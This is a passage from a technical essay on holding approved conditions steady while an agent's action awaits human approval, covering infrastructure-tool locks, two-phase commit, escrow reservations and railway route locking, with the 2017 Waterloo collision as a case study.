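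A fenced lock therefore combines a lock with a recheck. The recheck stops the wrong deletion, and the lock makes it less likely that the agent has prepared the action and obtained approval for nothing. Kleppmann suggests asking what would happen if a lock failed. An ordinary lease is enough if the result would be a duplicate email or a few cents of wasted computing, but if data would be lost, the resource has to do the recheck. Where it can't, the designer can have the lock service cancel the old holder's credentials before it grants the lock again, though a request already on its way may still get through.

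### What Terraform, HCP Terraform and Atlantis lock

Engineers who change cloud infrastructure often wait hours or days for an approval, and their tools lock different things during that time.

Terraform keeps a *state* file that records the resources it manages. According to HashiCorp's *State Locking*, if the file's storage supports locks, Terraform locks the file during every operation that could write to it, and stops if it can't get the lock. The lock lasts only as long as the command runs, so it doesn't cover the time a colleague spends reading a saved plan.

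Terraform uses a version check instead. In kansberry's thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum, the user apparentlymart explains that the state has a serial number that rises with each new version, and a saved plan contains the number it started from. If the plan started from version 41 and a colleague's change has since produced version 42, Terraform will not apply the plan. This can happen without any meaningful change. Another thread on the forum, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, gives the example of a command that only adds an existing resource to the state file.

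HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, holds a lock while a plan awaits approval. It groups infrastructure into workspaces, each with a queue of runs, and a run normally consists of making a plan and applying it. HashiCorp's *Remote operations* explains that a later run isn't planned until the current one finishes, because the current run might change what the later one would do. A run can pause in the "Needs Confirmation" state until an authorized person approves or rejects it, and all later runs wait behind it, according to HashiCorp's *Run states and stages*. Runs that only produce a plan can skip the queue, as can the planning stage of saved plans. HCP Terraform discards a saved plan if the workspace's Terraform state changes before somebody applies it.

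HCP Terraform also fixes the code version and variables for each run when the run starts. Unlike a lock, this doesn't stop anyone from editing the variables, but the run keeps using the old copy. If a manager lowers a spending limit stored in a variable while the run awaits approval, the run will still apply the old limit.

Atlantis, an open-source tool, runs Terraform from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review. Atlantis' *Locking* describes a lock that begins when a plan is run and ends when somebody merges or closes the pull request or deletes the plan. Anyone who tries to plan for the same directory and workspace from another pull request gets an error that links to the pull request holding the lock. Atlantis applies changes before the merge, so without the lock a second pull request could start from a main branch that no longer matches the infrastructure.

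| Tool | What it holds fixed | For how long | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform | The state file | While a command runs | Everything between plan and apply, though a new state version makes a saved plan invalid |
| HCP Terraform | The order of runs in one workspace, and each run's code and variables | From the start of the plan until the run ends | Other workspaces, and resources that people change directly |
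| Atlantis | One directory and workspace, against other pull requests | From the plan until the merge or closing | Other directories, Terraform commands outside Atlantis, and resources that people change directly |

None of the three puts a lock on the infrastructure itself. If Terraform manages S, a colleague can still use the cloud provider's website at 14:10 to start a restore job from S. The state file stays at version 41, so the saved plan is not stale. Terraform will then send a request to delete S, which only the provider can reject.

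HashiCorp's *New Terraform Planning Options* demonstrates a change made outside Terraform. Somebody deletes a few subnets (sections of a network) by hand on AWS's website, and Terraform detects this only when it compares its state with the real resources in a new plan. Even then, the approver may not see every outside change, because newer versions report only those related to something the plan would modify, according to IBM's Terraform support pages.

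### Signs that a lock is failing

The easiest sign to spot is an orphaned lock, which stays in place after its holder has gone. HashiCorp's *How to unlock a workspace locked by a run* attributes this to runs that were canceled or failed without releasing the workspace. No new run can start until a person removes the lock. In rare cases the canceled run is still going. Administrators can force it to end, but HashiCorp's *Manage and view runs* warns that this can lose the state or leave behind resources that Terraform no longer tracks.

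Terraform's lock has a similar command, "force-unlock". HashiCorp warns that using it while somebody else holds the lock can lead to several writers at once. The command requires the lock's unique identifier, which keeps people from removing the wrong lock. But the cloud provider never receives this identifier, so it doesn't work as a fencing token, and the provider will go on accepting the old holder's requests. The command doesn't modify the infrastructure, according to HashiCorp's *terraform force-unlock command*, so half-finished changes stay as they are. An operator should stop the old process before forcing a lock open and make a fresh plan afterwards. If operators force locks open every week, the locks probably last too long or the holders crash too often.

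Queues are harder to notice, because each person sees only their own wait. At the 3.1 changes an hour assumed earlier for S, an exclusive lock on the records behind the preview would delay about two changes during a 40-minute approval. On average, only one in 31 of those changes would have made the approval wrong.

A long queue can also leave the person waiting with out-of-date code. In *docs(adr): Project Locks 0002* (GenPage, 2023), a public discussion among Atlantis developers, one contributor points out that hours, days or weeks can pass between fetching the code and getting through all the locks to run the plan, so Atlantis has to check again that the code is current before it plans. He proposes taking the lock first, then checking the code, and keeping the lock through plan, apply and merge. Another contributor thinks users suffer less from waiting than from commands that fail as soon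 as they meet a lock and have to be retried by hand. He suggests automatic retries.

The most serious sign is that people work around the lock. One user in the same discussion says their team has "disabled Atlantis locking entirely" because it couldn't cope with many modules and many people working at once. Matalka's *Planning Doesn't Have To Lock* makes a similar complaint about locks that start at the planning stage, although his company sells a competing tool. These two sources don't show how common such workarounds are, but the temptation is clear, since Terraform itself has an option to skip its state lock for most commands. An organization can track how often people use that option, how old its locks are and how many changes reach the infrastructure by other routes. A team that turns off Atlantis's lock still has Terraform's version check on saved plans, so it has in effect replaced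 its lock with a recheck of the state file.

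## Holding several systems at once with two-phase commit or reservations

Each lock described so far covers a single system, but an approved action often changes several. Suppose the agent proposes buying a $50,000 disk array from a team's $100,000 budget instead of deleting S. It has to add an order to the purchasing database, subtract $50,000 from the team's balance in the budget ledger, and close the ticket in which a colleague asked for more space. If the order is added but the ledger change fails, the company has bought an array without deducting its price from any budget.

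Each system can make its own change completely or not at all, but none can undo a change in another. *Two-phase commit* is the classic protocol for making all three changes or none. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) cites notes that Gray published in 1978 as the protocol's source.

### Two-phase commit, message by message

One program acts as the *coordinator*, and the three systems are the *participants*. Each participant has received its change and locked the records involved, but has not yet made the change final.

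1. *Prepare.* The coordinator sends each participant a message asking whether it can carry out its change.
2. *Durable promise.* Each participant tests whatever its change depends on. The ledger, for example, tests whether the balance covers $50,000. If the test passes, the participant writes the change and its "yes" vote to disk.
3. *Vote.* The participant sends its vote. Until it votes yes, it may drop the change for any reason. Afterwards it must remain able both to complete the change and to undo it, however long the decision takes.
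4. *Decision.* If three yes votes arrive, the coordinator writes "commit" to its own disk. The purchase is final from that moment, even though no participant has heard about it yet. If a participant votes no or doesn't answer in time, the coordinator decides to abort.
5. *Announcement.* The coordinator sends out the decision. Each participant completes or discards its change and releases its locks.
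6. *Acknowledgement.* Each participant confirms that it has done so. The coordinator keeps its record and resends the decision until all three have confirmed.

| | What it writes to disk | What it keeps locked from its vote until the decision arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing database | The new order and its yes vote | The order and its number |
| Budget ledger | The old and new balance and its yes vote | The team's balance |
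| Ticket system | The old and new status and its yes vote | The ticket |
| Coordinator | The participants' names, then the decision | Nothing |

According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, a participant must record its vote on disk so that it can find out whether it voted yes when it restarts after a crash. If it did, it may no longer abort on its own.

For N participants, Gray and Lamport count 3N − 1 messages and N + 1 writes to disk, or eight messages and four writes for the three participants here. Their count assumes that one participant starts the protocol by preparing itself, which saves a message, and leaves out acknowledgements, which would add three. Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, in *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System*, describe variants that save messages and disk writes by specifying in advance what a participant should assume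 if the coordinator has no record of a transaction.

Two-phase commit protects an approved condition only if some participant tests it before voting yes and keeps it locked afterwards. The ledger does this for the balance. If the approval also depends on a spending rule in a policy file that none of the three systems reads, the rule can change at any time without affecting the votes.

### A participant that can neither commit nor abort

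Suppose the ledger votes yes and then the coordinator's machine fails. The ledger's records are consistent with two possibilities. In one, all three participants voted yes, the coordinator decided to commit, and the purchasing database placed the order before the failure. In the other, the ticket system voted no and the coordinator decided to abort. The order goes unpaid if the ledger aborts in the first case, and the team loses $50,000 and gets nothing if the ledger commits in the second.

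The ledger can contact the other participants. If one of them has received the decision, the ledger can follow it. If one has not voted yet, it can vote no, and all three can safely abort. But if all three have voted yes and are waiting, the only record of the decision may be on the failed machine, and the coordinator may even have decided to abort because a vote arrived too late. Until someone repairs the machine, the participants are *blocked*, and the balance, the order and the ticket stay locked.

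Skeen (1981), in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, worked out exactly which protocols have this problem. For every state a participant can be in, he lists the states that the others could be in at the same time. A protocol never blocks if, for every participant, two things hold:

- No state's list contains both "committed" and "aborted".
- A participant that can't yet be sure that everyone voted yes never has "committed" on its list.

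A participant that has voted yes and is waiting fails both tests, because another participant may already have committed or aborted.

Skeen's remedy, *three-phase commit*, adds a state between voting and committing. The coordinator tells every participant that all the votes were yes, waits for their replies, and only then commits. His proof assumes that the network never fails and reliably reports which machines have crashed, but on a real network a slow machine looks the same as a dead one. According to the University of Washington's *The Bad News Theorems*, a communications failure can block a participant under every commit protocol. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) favors ordinary two-phase commit in which each participant runs on a group of machines. Google's Spanner database works this way, according to *Consus* (2016).

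### What several coordinators can and can't fix

Gray and Lamport's *Paxos Commit* avoids keeping a single copy of the decision by recording each participant's vote on several machines. It uses Paxos, an algorithm that lets a group of machines agree on one value even if some fail. With 2F + 1 machines, the protocol keeps working as long as F + 1 of them do, so it can tolerate the loss of one machine out of three.

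A vote counts once a majority of the machines have recorded it. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so if the leading coordinator fails, its replacement will find every vote that counted by reading the records of a majority. If it finds no vote from a participant, it can record "aborted" for that participant. The outcome follows from the recorded votes, so no single disk holds information that the rest of the system needs. For the disk array, surviving one failure would take twelve messages instead of eight, and five disk writes instead of four.

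If the decision depends on a human approver, three working coordinators will wait as long as one. A designer could treat the approver as a fourth participant whose approval counts as a yes vote. Both protocols abort when a vote doesn't arrive in time, so a slow approver would count as a no. The abort would free the locks, but the agent would have to start over.

### Thirty minutes between prepare and commit

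It is tempting to put the approval between the votes and the decision, because the approver would then be looking at a purchase that is certain to go through. Suppose the coordinator has three yes votes at 10:00 and the approver replies at 10:30. For those thirty minutes:

- Nobody can charge anything to the team's budget or pay money into it.
- The colleague who opened the ticket can't change or withdraw it, and if the system locks whole tickets, she can't add a comment either.
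- The order and its number stay reserved in the purchasing database.
- Any fact that a participant locked for reading stays as it was. If the ledger did this with the team's spending limit, a manager who wants to lower the limit has to wait until after the purchase.
- Other transactions that are waiting for the balance keep the locks they already have, so the queue can spread to other teams.

Each such approval holds the team's budget for half an hour, so at most two can go through per hour. If five agents ask at 10:00, the fifth request doesn't reach an approver until noon. The wait also makes blocking more likely, because the coordinator has more time to crash between the votes and the decision. If that gap is normally one second, a half-hour wait makes it 1,800 times as long.

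The designer can avoid all this by getting approval before preparing, so that the locks last about a second. But then the approved conditions can again change during the thirty minutes, so each participant has to recheck them before it votes.

### Prepared transactions in PostgreSQL

In the PostgreSQL database, the prepare step is a command called PREPARE TRANSACTION. An ordinary transaction ends when its connection breaks, but a prepared one is no longer tied to a connection. PostgreSQL stores it on disk, so it can almost certainly still be committed after the database crashes. If an agent prepares a transaction and then crashes, restarting the database won't release the transaction's locks.

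The PostgreSQL manual warns against leaving transactions prepared for a long time, because they keep their locks and interfere with VACUUM, which reclaims space from old row versions. In extreme cases the database could shut down, because PostgreSQL numbers transactions with a counter that eventually starts over, and a forgotten prepared transaction can prevent it from processing old rows before that happens. The PREPARE TRANSACTION command is for programs that commit or roll back as soon as all the other databases have prepared. Crunchy Data's *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, a hosted copy of the manual page, recommends setting the permitted number of prepared transactions to zero if no outside program keeps track of them. So prepared transactions are poorly suited to holding an action that is waiting for a person.

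### Heuristic decisions

An operator can end the wait by committing or rolling back the prepared transaction by hand. PostgreSQL lists its prepared transactions in the pg_prepared_xacts view. If the operator acts without knowing what the coordinator decided, database engineers call this a *heuristic decision*. It breaks the promise the participant made when it voted yes.

Suppose payroll has to go through, so at 10:20 the ledger's administrator rolls back the agent's transaction. When the approver says yes at 10:30, the purchasing database commits the order and the ticket closes, but the ledger still shows the team with its $100,000. The protocol can't repair this. At best, the ledger reports the mismatch when the coordinator's decision arrives, and a person corrects the books.

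Before guessing, the operator should check the coordinator's log and then the other participants. If the log records a decision, or another participant has already committed or aborted, the operator should follow that outcome. Otherwise, the operator has to compare the consequences of wrongly committing and wrongly aborting. A missing ledger entry is easy to add later, whereas an order that has reached the supplier may be hard to cancel. It also helps to record each heuristic decision, with the transaction's identifier, before carrying it out.

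### Services that offer no prepare step

Agents often can't use two-phase commit because most outside services have no prepare step. A hosted ticket system typically accepts requests to open, change or close a ticket, but not a request to prepare to close one and wait. *Reservable transactions* says that many database systems don't offer a visible prepared state either, and that where they do, the blocking and delays can severely reduce each system's control over its own work. Prepared records also stay locked until the coordinator sends its decision, and few companies would let a customer's software decide how long their stock records stay locked.

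If only one of the three systems lacks a prepare step, the coordinator can leave that system until last. The coordinator prepares the purchasing database and the ledger, asks the ticket system to close the ticket, and then commits the other two if the ticket closes or aborts them if it doesn't. If the ticket system doesn't respond, the coordinator can't tell whether the ticket closed, and the two prepared systems stay locked until someone finds out.

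### Reserving an amount instead of locking the balance

The approval of the disk array requires only that $50,000 of the balance still be available. A *reservation* holds that amount and leaves the rest for others to use.

O'Neil (1986), in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, shows how a database can do this for quantities that programs change by adding or subtracting. For each quantity, the database keeps the lowest and highest value it could end up with, given that every pending change may still either commit or abort. It grants a request only if all the conditions it has already accepted, and the new one, would hold at those extremes. O'Neil's example is about stock, but his numbers also work as a budget in thousands of dollars:

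| Event | Lowest possible balance | Highest possible balance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| The agent reserves 50 for the disk array, and the balance must not go below 0 | 50 | 100 |
| A colleague asks for 50 and wants at least 20 to remain: refused, since the lowest would be 0 | 50 | 100 |
| She asks for 20 instead and wants at least 30 to remain: granted | 30 | 100 |
| The agent asks for another 20: refused, since the lowest would be 10 and she has a guarantee of 30 | 30 | 100 |
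| A supplier announces a refund of 30 | 30 | 130 |
| The approver accepts the disk array, and the 50 leaves the account | 30 | 80 |
| The colleague cancels | 50 | 80 |
| The refund arrives | 80 | 80 |

The method works because the order of additions and subtractions doesn't affect the total. The database checks only the lowest and highest possible totals, since every combination of commits and aborts falls between them. For each pending request, it stores a journal entry with the amount and the condition, then applies or deletes that entry when the request ends.

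O'Neil had slow human decisions in mind. He describes a clerk who enters a customer's order, reads out the price and delivery date, and waits while the customer thinks about it. With ordinary locks, the wait would block everyone else's orders for the same goods. With escrow, the wait is harmless as long as the transaction has made only escrow changes and the database has written the reservation to disk. The disk write amounts to a yes vote in two-phase commit, after which O'Neil says there is "no hurry at all" about sending the decision. Ten requests for $10,000 each could wait for approval at the same time from a budget of $100,000.

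Some refusals turn out to be unnecessary. For example, the agent's request for another 20 would have succeeded after the colleague canceled. An earlier method by Reuter made requests wait in uncertain cases, which can cause deadlocks that are very hard to detect. O'Neil's version answers immediately and lets the program or the clerk decide whether to try again. He also doubts that each program should set its own minimum, because that minimum disappears when the transaction ends. He prefers that an administrator set one lasting limit for the account.

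Databases now offer escrow as a feature. Oracle's *Using Lock-Free Reservation* describes it for numeric columns that programs change by addition or subtraction. Shrira, Tian and Terry moved the escrow code from the server to the clients so that it would work with ordinary storage servers. But escrow doesn't help with conditions that aren't amounts, such as "no legal hold covers S", or when a manager sets the spending limit to a new figure.

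### Promises about other kinds of conditions

*Isolation Support for Service-based Applications* (Greenfield, Fekete and colleagues, 2007) extends the idea from amounts to conditions in general. A client sends a program called a promise manager a list of conditions and how long they need to hold. The manager either rejects the request or guarantees the conditions for a period that may be shorter than the client wanted. The manager doesn't make clients wait, so it can't cause a deadlock.

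A condition can name a particular thing (room 212 on a certain date), a quantity (five pink widgets) or a property (any room on the fifth floor). A property condition would suit snapshot S. With a lock, the agent had to stop the clean-up script from deleting one particular newer backup, whereas a promise that at least one newer backup will remain would let the script delete all but one. The promise would also resolve the deadlock between the two agents that each wanted to delete one backup because the other existed. The second agent's request would fail at once, because the first agent's request already depends on the copy the second wants to delete.

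Promises add up, unlike ordinary database rules. A balance of 120 satisfies both the rule "at least 100" and the rule "at least 50", but if two clients hold promises for 100 and 50, the balance has to stay at 150 or more because both may withdraw their money. Promises about properties are more complicated. If one guest has been promised a room with a view and another asks for any room on the fifth floor, room 512 may suit both. The manager has to match rooms to promises and may need to move the first guest to another room with a view.

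The client's action and the release of the promise happen as one indivisible step, so if a gallery has promised someone a painting and the purchase fails, the promise stays in force. A client that needs more can also exchange a promise of $100 for one of $200, keeping the first until it has the second.

The researchers built a prototype that checks all outstanding promises after every action and reverses the action if it broke one. Each check runs inside a short database transaction, so the locks don't last as long as the promise. The prototype handles promises about named things and quantities, but not about properties. The paper reports no measurements of speed or of how many requests the manager would turn away. As with locks, the guarantee depends on every change going through the manager.

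### Try, confirm, cancel

Programmers use a similar pattern, *try-confirm-cancel*, when each service has its own reservation feature but no common manager exists. For the disk array it could work like this:

- *Try*: the ledger sets aside $50,000, the purchasing database saves a draft order, and the ticket changes to "awaiting approval". Each system finishes its own short transaction and releases its locks.
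- *Confirm*: once the approver agrees, the ledger spends the $50,000, the draft becomes an order, and the ticket closes.
- *Cancel*: if the approver refuses or a try fails, the ledger releases the money, the purchasing database deletes the draft, and the ticket reopens.

The steps resemble two-phase commit, but the systems hold reservations between steps instead of database locks, so colleagues can still comment on the ticket and spend the rest of the budget. However, they also see an intermediate state, and every program that reads the balance has to subtract the reserved amount.

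Because messages can get lost, the agent's program has to repeat a confirm or cancel until it gets an answer. Each service must recognize repeated requests, or the ledger might spend the $50,000 twice. A delayed try can also arrive after its cancel. If the ledger ignores the cancel because it has no matching reservation, and then accepts the try, the money stays reserved and nothing releases it. So the ledger has to record the cancel and refuse the late try.

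A card authorization hold is a familiar kind of reservation. At check-in, a hotel asks the guest's bank to authorize $400, and the bank reduces the guest's available credit by that amount without moving any money. At checkout, the hotel charges the actual bill, say $340, and the bank releases the rest. The hotel doesn't have to know the final amount in advance, and the guest can keep using the card.

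### When a reservation expires and who bears the loss

Like a lease, a reservation needs an expiry time in case the agent crashes. While it lasts, it burdens the owner of the resource and everyone the owner has to turn away. The hotel can't sell a promised room, and the guest can't spend the $400. After it expires, the risk passes to whoever was relying on it. If the $50,000 was reserved until 10:30 and the approver agrees at 10:31, the agent may find the money gone and have to ask for a new approval. If the card hold expires before the hotel charges the bill, the guest may have used up the credit, and the hotel has to collect from someone who has already left. The length of a card hold depends on the card network, the bank and the type of business, so a designer has to look it up for each case.

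With a long expiry time, abandoned reservations can tie up much of the budget. Suppose agents make four requests an hour for $10,000 each, and one request in ten ends in a crash without a cancel. The average number of abandoned reservations held at once is the rate at which they occur times how long each one lasts. With a 24-hour expiry that is 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 reservations, or $96,000 of the $100,000 budget. With a two-hour expiry it is 0.8, or $8,000. But if one approver in five takes longer than two hours, those approvals will arrive after the reservation has expired. The agent could start with a short reservation and extend it while the request is still open, so that only crashed requests expire.

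When an action needs several reservations, one can expire before all of them are confirmed. For example, the purchasing database might confirm the order at 10:29:59, and a second later the ledger might reject the spending because its reservation has expired. As after a wrong heuristic decision, one system has made its change and the other hasn't. The agent's program should therefore start confirming only if every reservation has enough time left for several retries, and it should begin with the change that is easiest to undo. Here that means taking the money before placing the order.

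Since the ledger stores the reservation, it can reject a late confirm without a fencing token from a separate lock service. Greenfield and colleagues' promise manager does this by returning a "promise-expired" error. A reservation can also fail before it expires, for example if a fire destroys the promised stock or a supplier doesn't deliver. Greenfield and colleagues treat these failures as serious exceptions for the client to handle. Who pays for them depends on the contract, and a free reservation from an outside service may come with no right to compensation.

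## Route locking on railways, a case where holding the conditions is required

If a hold on a budget expires too soon, the company can usually cover the loss with money, but a railway can't let a hold expire while a train is approaching, because the train may already be too close to stop. So before a train enters a junction, the signaling system locks the route ahead of it and keeps it locked until the train has gone through or can no longer reach the junction.

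*Points* (called switches in America) are movable rails that send a train onto one of two tracks. An *interlocking* is a system of controls that prevents signalers from setting unsafe combinations of points and signals in an area.

### One train through a junction

Pachl (2021), in *Railway Signalling Principles*, describes a small junction where a single line branches off a double line. It has five sets of points, each with a "normal" and a "reverse" position, and twelve possible routes. Suppose a train arrives on track 1 and has to cross track 2 to reach the branch, C. The textbook calls this route 11-C, because it starts at signal 11. Setting it takes six steps:

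1. *Request.* The signaler presses a button for the start of the route and another for its end. Under Transport for NSW's *Signalling Control Systems* (2011), a standard from the Australian state of New South Wales, the interlocking then checks that no conflicting route is set and that all the points are either in the right position or free to move. Otherwise it refuses, and the signaler has to try again later.
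2. *Moving the points.* The interlocking moves points 3, 4 and 5 to reverse and leaves 1 and 2 at normal.
3. *Locking and proving them.* A mechanical lock grips the movable rails so that they can't shift under the train. Electrical switches called detectors pass a current only if the rails are locked in the right position. Engineers say that this current "proves" the points.
4. *Barring other routes.* The interlocking refuses every route that conflicts with 11-C.
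5. *Proving the track clear.* A *track circuit* sends a current through the rails of each section. A train's wheels short-circuit it, so the section counts as clear only while the current arrives.
6. *Clearing the signal.* Only now does signal 11 turn green.

The interlocking tests for conflicts before it sets the route and doesn't queue refused requests, so no request can start a deadlock by holding half a route while it waits for the other half.

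When engineers design a junction, they list the conditions for each route in a control table. Each row gives the required position of the points and the other routes that the route bars. Route 11-C bars all eleven others. Route 11-B1, straight ahead on track 1, bars seven, so another train can use one of the remaining four at the same time. The table has to list these conflicts separately because conflicting routes can need the same point positions. A train coming the other way on track 1 needs points 1 to 4 in the same positions as a train on 11-B1, so checking the points alone would let the two meet head-on.

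A red signal is enough to keep a train with a driver out of a locked route, but it won't stop a parked wagon that starts to roll. Where this could happen, railways also set points on the neighboring track to lead away from the route or fit a derailer, which forces the wagon off the rails before it reaches the route.

### Canceling the route when a train is coming

The signaler may have to cancel 11-C, for example because it is the wrong route. If no train is near when the signaler turns the signal back to red, the interlocking frees the route immediately. If a driver has already seen the green signal, the train may run past the signal before it can stop, so the points have to stay where they are.

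US federal rules, in eCFR's *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* (1968), define *approach locking* as electric locking that is effective while a train approaches a signal showing "proceed". After the signal returns to its most restrictive display, the locking prevents any movement of the points in the route, and any "proceed" signal for a conflicting route, until a set time has passed. *Time locking* does the same whether or not a train is approaching. Another paragraph of these rules, copied in PocketLaw's *Approach or time locking; where required* (1984), requires one or the other at every controlled signal where the route or the direction of traffic can change.

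The approach lock takes effect when canceling the route would start to affect the driver. According to Pachl, this is the place where canceling would change a signal in front of the train. Transport for NSW puts it at the moment the driver has seen the green signal, or an earlier signal that implies it. Before that, the signaler can change the route freely. Some railways, especially those that follow German principles, lock the route fully as soon as the signal clears, wherever the train is.

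In New South Wales the timer generally runs for 120 seconds, or 60 seconds for signals on the ground that control shunting. EULYNX's *Route Approach Locking*, part of a European data model for signaling, explains that the delay must keep the route locked until the approaching train has certainly stopped or can stop short of the signal. Engineers calculate the delay from distance and speed. Dutton's *Approach Distances And Times* cites an American rule that uses the time a train takes at 30 miles an hour, starting 1,500 feet before the approach signal (the one that warns the driver about the next signal). If the approach signal stands 4,000 feet before signal 11, the train has 5,500 feet to cover at 44 feet per second, which takes 125 seconds. By then a faster train has either stopped or passed the signal, and once it has passed, the track circuits keep the points locked under it. A slower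 train may still be approaching, but it needs little distance to stop.

This timer differs from a lease, which can run out while its holder is still about to act. The railway first withdraws permission by turning the signal red, then starts the timer. The delay has to allow for a driver who saw green a moment earlier. In software, this would mean making the target system refuse new requests from the old holder, waiting until any request already on its way must have arrived, and then giving the lock to someone else.

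Approach locking can end early if there is evidence that the train isn't coming. In New South Wales, the interlocking can release it if the approach tracks are empty or if the train has passed the signal and occupied the next two track circuits. Some newer interlockings there dropped the second method to simplify their design. Greaves (2005) describes the effect in *Quick Release of Approach Locking*, a proposal for the state's railways. If a second train was already approaching, the approach tracks weren't empty, so the route stayed locked for the full 120 seconds even though the first train had gone by. Greaves says this has "a major impact at junctions".

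Greaves wanted to restore the quick release, but an interlocking can't easily tell a train from a broken track circuit, since both make a section appear occupied. His preferred solution relies on the order in which a train occupies the first two sections past the signal, A and B. A passing train occupies A, then both sections, then only B, and the interlocking releases the approach lock only if it detects these states in this order. Greaves found no stable failure that could imitate the sequence, although an intermittent fault affecting both sections might do so with unlucky timing. He argued that such a fault is unlikely in the few minutes after the same circuits worked well enough to clear the signal.

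### Release behind the train, and the cost to other trains

Route locking in the narrow sense begins when the train passes signal 11. The rules in the eCFR define it as electric locking that takes effect when a train passes a signal that lets it proceed, and that keeps any points ahead of the train in its route from moving. They allow *sectional release*, in which the locking on each section ends as the train clears it. Without sectional release, the interlocking holds all the points until the train has cleared the last of them.

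Sectional release needs two safeguards, according to Pachl. Each section must be longer than the greatest distance between two neighboring axles, or it could appear empty while the middle of a carriage is above it. The interlocking also has to release the sections in order, so that a false "clear" further along the route can't unlock points the train hasn't reached.

The table below shows how long 11-C would be held for one train. I made up the distances. The driver must see a favorable signal 1,200 meters before signal 11, points 1 to 4 lie in the first 300 meters after it, and the last points end 800 meters after it. Both trains run at constant speed, and the points take 10 seconds to move, lock and prove.

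| Part of the hold | Passenger train, 400 m long, 72 km/h | Freight train, 800 m long, 36 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the route | 10 s | 10 s |
| Running 1,200 m to signal 11 | 60 s | 120 s |
| Front of the train running 800 m through the junction | 40 s | 80 s |
| Rest of the train following | 20 s | 80 s |
| **Total if the whole route is released at once** | **130 s** | **290 s** |
| **Total for points 1 to 4 with sectional release** | **105 s** | **240 s** |

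If every train were like this passenger train and took 11-C, the junction could handle at most 27 trains an hour, or 12 if they were all freight trains. Real timetables also need some spare time. With sectional release, a following train that continues straight along track 1 doesn't have to wait for points 5, so it can get its route 25 seconds earlier behind the passenger train and 50 seconds earlier behind the freight train.

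Sectional release can't shorten the 60 seconds in which the passenger train is still approaching and the junction is empty. Those seconds are nearly half of the hold, and they are needed to give the driver a signal early enough to act on. If the route is canceled, the 120-second timer can block the junction for nearly as long as the passenger train would have.

Many railways also lock an *overlap*, a stretch of track beyond the signal where the route ends, in case a train brakes badly and slides past the signal. Locking the overlap blocks still more routes, so some railways let two routes share an overlap, on the assumption that two trains won't overrun their signals at the same time.

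British efforts to shorten the hold include RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1979), which made release times depend on the spacing of the signals. RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1988) reduced those times for major stations and critical junctions but still required a hold.

### Why the driver can't check the points instead

Trains can't stop quickly enough for drivers to look at the points and brake when something is wrong. According to Pachl, the friction available between steel wheels and steel rails is on average an eighth of what road vehicles have, so the braking distance can be much longer than the distance a driver can see. If drivers could check the points by sight and brake in time, the junction would stay open much longer.

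A train at speed v that slows at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If b is 0.7 meters per second squared, an assumed value for a passenger train, stopping takes about 286 meters from 72 km/h and 1,140 meters from 144 km/h. The fault the driver would have to spot is tiny. For points that springs return to their usual position, the US rules require the signal to show its most restrictive display when there is a gap of a quarter of an inch. A driver can't see a gap that small from 286 meters away, even in daylight on straight track.

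A recheck is useful only while the person or program can still act on a bad result. For a train, the last such moment comes at least one braking distance before the points, and railways put the recheck there. The driver reads a signal, which displays the result of the interlocking's current tests of the points and track, and can still stop if it is unfavorable. US rules require enough space between signals for a train to obey them without emergency braking. Once the train is too close to stop, a recheck would come too late, and only approach locking protects it.

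The interlocking keeps testing the conditions while it holds the route. US rules require safety circuits to follow the *closed-circuit principle*, in which a current flows as long as all is well and the equipment goes to its most restrictive state if the current stops for any reason. A broken wire, a failed power supply or points that lose their lock should turn the signal red. A train that still has room to brake will then stop, but one that is already too close may only slow down, so the continuous test can't replace the lock.

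The closed-circuit principle guards against a missing current but not against one that flows when it shouldn't. Rust on the rails can keep wheels from short-circuiting a track circuit, so many railways require a minimum number of trains over each section, typically one a day. If that minimum isn't met, they order the next driver to proceed slowly enough to stop for any obstruction. *Axle counters* compare the number of axles entering a section with the number leaving it. After a fault, an operator may reset a counter to zero while a forgotten train stands in the section. If a second train with the same number of axles then enters and the first one leaves, the count returns to zero and the section appears empty while the second train is still in it.

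### A green signal over points that lay halfway

On August 15, 2017, an interlocking at London's Waterloo station cleared a signal for a route over points that were in neither of their two positions. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, traces the cause to wires that a tester had added two days earlier.

The points, numbered 1524, had three pairs of movable ends, A, B and C, which were supposed to move together. Originally, a single detection circuit ran through all three. In June 2017, during work to enlarge the station, engineers gave C its own circuit. This was safe because the interlocking still required both circuits to show the right position. But testers also used a test desk, a panel that imitates the signals from trackside equipment, and nobody had updated its design, so it could no longer imitate C. On August 13, a tester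 made it work by connecting the two circuits with extra wires. He didn't follow the required procedure, under which a different tester would have checked the wiring against the drawings. The wires were still in place when the line reopened.

From then on, a current from C could make A and B appear to be in position when they were not. Trains ran normally on August 14 because all three ends happened to be in the right position. The test plan required staff to fix them there with padlocked clips and disconnect the motors, but A and B had not been secured. At about 01:40 the next morning, testers commanded the points to go to reverse and then back to normal, twice. C stayed at normal. When A and B started to move back, the current from C falsely indicated that they were already there, which cut the power to their motor and left them partway and unlocked.

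Two incoming trains passed over the A end later that morning without trouble, because they came from the direction in which wheels push the rails into place. Afterwards the rails drifted back to the middle. At 05:40 a signaler set a route out of platform 11. The panel showed nothing wrong, and the driver got a green signal. The ten-coach train was moving at about 15 mph when the driver noticed the points and braked. About three seconds later it hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but services were badly disrupted until the middle of the next day.

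RAIB commended the driver and noted that drivers are neither required nor expected to check points in this situation. Even at this low speed the warning came too late, because the train covered roughly 19 meters in three seconds and would have needed 32 meters to stop at the braking rate assumed above.

The lock had not released. As with Atlassian's list of wrong identifiers, the condition was already false when the system gave approval. Another electrical check just before the signal cleared would also have passed, because it would have used the same wires. The driver's eyes and the padlocked clips were useful because they didn't depend on those wires. For an agent, this suggests that a recheck of an important fact should, where possible, use a different source from the original check. If the preview for snapshot S and the recheck read the same faulty inventory, the recheck will repeat the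 preview's error.

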